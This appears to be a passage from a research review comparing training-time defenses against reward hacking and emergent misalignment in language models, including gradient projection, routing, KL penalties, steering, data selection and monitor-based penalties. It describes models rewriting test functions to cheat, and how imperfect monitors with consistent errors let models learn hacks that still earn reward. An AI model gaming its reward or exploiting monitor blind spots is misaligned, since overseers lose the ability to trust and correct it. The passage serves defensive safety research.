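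To first order, removing only a share β of the movement along v reduces interference from cos²θ to β cos²θ. Halving β would halve both the protection and the interference. However, Hu and colleagues found that Adam can undo a partial reduction, so the developer would have to apply the reduction to the final update.

### Why distant alignment data protect less

The alignment data mattered as well as the method. In the sycophancy test, examples about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on those problems, but examples from more distant subjects did not. In the medical test, a more diverse set of safety examples worked better than the small set of helpful, honest and harmless replies.

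Azarbal and colleagues studied this effect in a simpler experiment. They taught a Gemma model to name a color for each combination of a point and a trigger word, such as "table" or "happy". The words came from seven categories, including objects, foods and positive emotions, and the model learned the rule perfectly. The researchers then reversed the colors for positive emotions only. After the model was trained on the new rule, its accuracy on every other category fell to zero.

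Adding one word from another category to the training data usually restored the old answer for that word and little else. With five words from one category, accuracy began to recover in other categories too. Negative emotions were the hardest to protect, while random strings, which have the least in common with positive emotions, recovered most easily. Adding a single random string restored much of the accuracy on unseen strings.

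Overlap between gradients may explain this. Alignment data about a distant subject produce a gradient that overlaps little with the harmful change, so projecting against it removes little of that change. Data about a similar subject protect better, but their gradient probably also overlaps more with the wanted learning, so projection may interfere more with that learning.

### What simpler defenses achieve against emergent misalignment

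Projection is worth using only if it works better than methods that are much easier to use. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025) tested several of these easier methods on models trained to give subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. They checked whether each method prevented broad misalignment and whether the model could still learn the narrow behavior, harmless new tasks and mathematics.

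The defenses included preventative steering, an inoculation prompt and a KL penalty. Another method mixed in ordinary instruction-following examples amounting to 5% of the training data. The researchers chose these examples either at random or by how strongly they opposed misalignment. To score an example, they compared its average loss on deliberately misaligned models, L_mis, with its loss on the aligned model, L_al:

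score = (L_mis − L_al) / (L_al + ε)

ε is a small constant that keeps examples with a very low L_al from dominating the ranking. A high score means the aligned model assigns the reply a much higher probability than the misaligned models do. The misaligned models had never trained on the dataset being tested. The highest-scoring examples included many refusals, which made the trained model less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out.

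The table averages the misalignment results over the four subjects for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A high figure in the third column means the model learned the narrow behavior in its data. The arithmetic task redefined the ordinary operators, so a plus sign might mean division. The Faroese task consisted of questions about Faroese texts. The last column gives a smaller model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics after reinforcement learning. That model scored 66.3% before training.

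| Defense | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned on the trained subject | Altered arithmetic | Faroese | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 34.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.3% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 35.3% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 35.6% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| Random examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
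| Selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 35.7% | 40.3% | Not reported |

Selected examples nearly eliminated the broad misalignment without measurably reducing the narrow behavior or performance on the harmless tasks. This is a demanding standard for projection to meet, because using selected examples changes only the data, adds about 5% to training, and requires scoring the candidates once. The results were weaker on the 32-billion-weight Qwen model, where selected examples lowered average misalignment from 30.3% to 4.5%, the same as inoculation prompting, but preserved more of the narrow behavior.

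The other defenses affected wanted skills quite differently. Preventative steering didn't interfere with arithmetic or Faroese, but it kept the model from improving through reinforcement learning, even at a fifth of the steering strength. This may be because the "evil" vector spoils most of the replies the model writes during training, leaving few correct answers to reinforce.

*In-Training Defenses* applied its KL penalty to the training data itself, which discouraged the model from changing its answers to the problems it was supposed to learn. This made the altered arithmetic impossible to learn. *Selective Generalization* applied its penalty to separate alignment data, which leaves the model freer to change on the task. The two papers' findings on KL penalties therefore don't really conflict.

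*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies the penalty to changes in the model's predictions of the words in the prompt and does not penalize changes in the reply. On three tasks, this kept the hacking rate below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training. Like projection, the method constrains the model without a list of known hacks, but it does not need a direction to block.

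Most of Kaczér and colleagues' figures come from single training runs, so differences of a few points may be noise. Their general questions also lacked cues from the training data. Dubiński and colleagues found with mixed data and inoculation prompts that misalignment can reappear when such cues are present, so the low misalignment rates on those questions may overstate the protection.

### What monitors cost in reinforcement learning

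Reward hacking makes it harder to define how much a defense reduces wanted skills, because hacking itself can keep a model from learning the task. In the Countdown-Code experiments of Ward and colleagues, two of the three models trained without any defense collapsed, and average performance on puzzles without the loophole fell far below that of the starting model. A model trained on the same problems with the loophole closed is therefore a better baseline than an undefended model, which is easy to beat.

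*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) uses this standard. In its coding environment, Qwen3-4B solves difficult programming problems but can define its own version of the function that runs the tests. The untrained model almost never does this. In an early release of the benchmark, with three runs per setting, the model hacked about 79% of the time after training with the loophole.

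The early release compared inoculation prompting with two defenses that use a monitor: a penalty that canceled the reward for a correct solution, and screening, which left flagged replies out of training.

With a perfect monitor, both penalties and screening nearly eliminated hacking, and the models solved more problems than those trained without the loophole. Preventing the behavior therefore doesn't have to cost any wanted skill. The researchers then made the monitor wrong at random on 10% or 30% of replies, and also tried two realistic monitors, a probe and a language model acting as a judge:

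- Less accurate monitors led to worse coding. The correlation between accuracy and final performance was 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties.
- At the same accuracy, screening preserved about 2.3 percentage points more coding performance than penalties. But hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs and only one penalty run.
- The judge was right only about half the time during training. As a penalty it still gave some protection, because it caught most of the hacks, but its false alarms reduced learning considerably.
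- Inoculation prompts gave modest and very uneven protection. The most protective prompt also caused the largest loss of coding performance.

Penalties and screening both do harm when a good solution is mistaken for a hack. A penalty applies to the whole reply, so training can discourage parts of the solution that have nothing to do with cheating. Screening removes the solution from the batch, which leaves the model less to learn from and gives any undetected hacks more influence.

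The reward values show why a developer can't avoid hacking just by accepting a mild penalty. A successful reply earned 3.5 points, a failed one usually earned 0.5 for its format, and the penalty was 3. With a monitor that catches 90% of hacks, the average reward for hacking is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

A failed honest attempt earns less than this, so training still favors hacking on problems the model can't solve. Raising the penalty to 4 would lower the average to −0.1. But a correct, honest solution that the monitor mistakenly flagged would then earn −0.5, less than a failed honest attempt.

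A larger follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), reported less encouraging results for realistic monitors. It ran each experiment ten times and used probes trained on data from outside the environment. Most models penalized by a probe or a judge still learned to hack. With the judge, final coding performance was only slightly better than before training, and with the probe it was slightly worse. Simulated monitors that made random errors on 10% or 30% of replies did as well as the realistic monitors or better, even when the realistic ones were more accurate before training.

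A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how much using it will harm the model's wanted skills. If the monitor's errors are consistent rather than random, the model can exploit the pattern to find a form of hacking that still earns reward, and training then does little to teach it the real task.

### Comparing the costs

The methods differ in what they add to training and in how they lose useful learning:

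| Method | What it adds to training | How wanted learning is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient projection | Gradients on extra examples, and memory for the blocked directions | It overlaps with a blocked direction |
| Gradient routing | New weights or reserved ones, a monitor, and usually anchor training | It ends up in the part that the developer deletes |
| Penalty or screening | A monitor | False alarms discourage or discard good replies |
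| KL penalty | A second prediction from the original model | The penalty discourages useful changes too |
| Steering or inoculation | A vector or a prompt | The vector or prompt suppresses related lessons, or spoils the model's own attempts |
| Selected examples | A little more data, and scoring it once | Little measured loss so far |

Most of the extra computation in projection comes from keeping its directions up to date. The shortcut in *GradShield*, which uses only the starting model's gradients, would avoid that work but could leave the directions out of date. Memory is less of a concern with adapters, because a direction for an adapter with 0.7% as many weights as the model takes 0.7% as much space as one for the full model.

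Confining training to trusted directions means the developer doesn't have to compute new gradients on bad examples, but it leaves the model less room to learn. This apparently did little harm in the experiments of Deng and colleagues, where the best true reward was almost as high with one trusted direction as with ten. However, their comparison doesn't include a model trained without the loophole, so it doesn't show how much more the model could have learned. Their task was also close to the clean examples that supplied the directions, so a task that required a new skill would be a harder test.

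Routing usually adds little computation to the updates, and one modular model can replace several separately filtered ones. The main risk to wanted skills comes at the end, when the developer deletes part of the network. Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on five variations of programming problems with less familiar prompts. In four of them, deleting the forget adapter lowered performance by 3 to 7 percentage points, even though the model had rarely been hacking on these problems.

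These losses need different remedies. If projection slows the learning of a skill, more training may be enough, provided the model can learn the skill in other ways. If routing has stored a skill in the part of the model to be deleted, more of the same training can store even more of it there. The developer has to train the retained part by itself, through anchor training or a short repair after deletion. This requires examples free of the unwanted behavior, much as projection requires examples to compute a direction.

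None of these experiments directly compares gradient projection with gradient routing. Azarbal and colleagues included projection and listed routing as future work. Ward and colleagues didn't test projection, Deng and colleagues didn't test routing, and Kaczér and colleagues tested neither. Riché and colleagues came closest by comparing frozen adapters with concept ablation, but these are only related to the two methods.

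Countdown-Code would suit the missing test because Ward and colleagues have published their code and already have results for several other defenses. Each method could receive the same flagged replies. Projection would use them to compute a blocked direction, routing to decide which weights to update, and the penalty to lower the reward. The researchers would also train a model with the loophole closed and report how much of that model's improvement each method recovered. If accuracy rose from 60% to 80% with the loophole closed and to 75% with a defense, the defense would have recovered three-quarters of the improvement. Varying each method's strength and giving all of them the same amount of compute would show whether projection preserves more of the wanted skill at the same rate of cheating.
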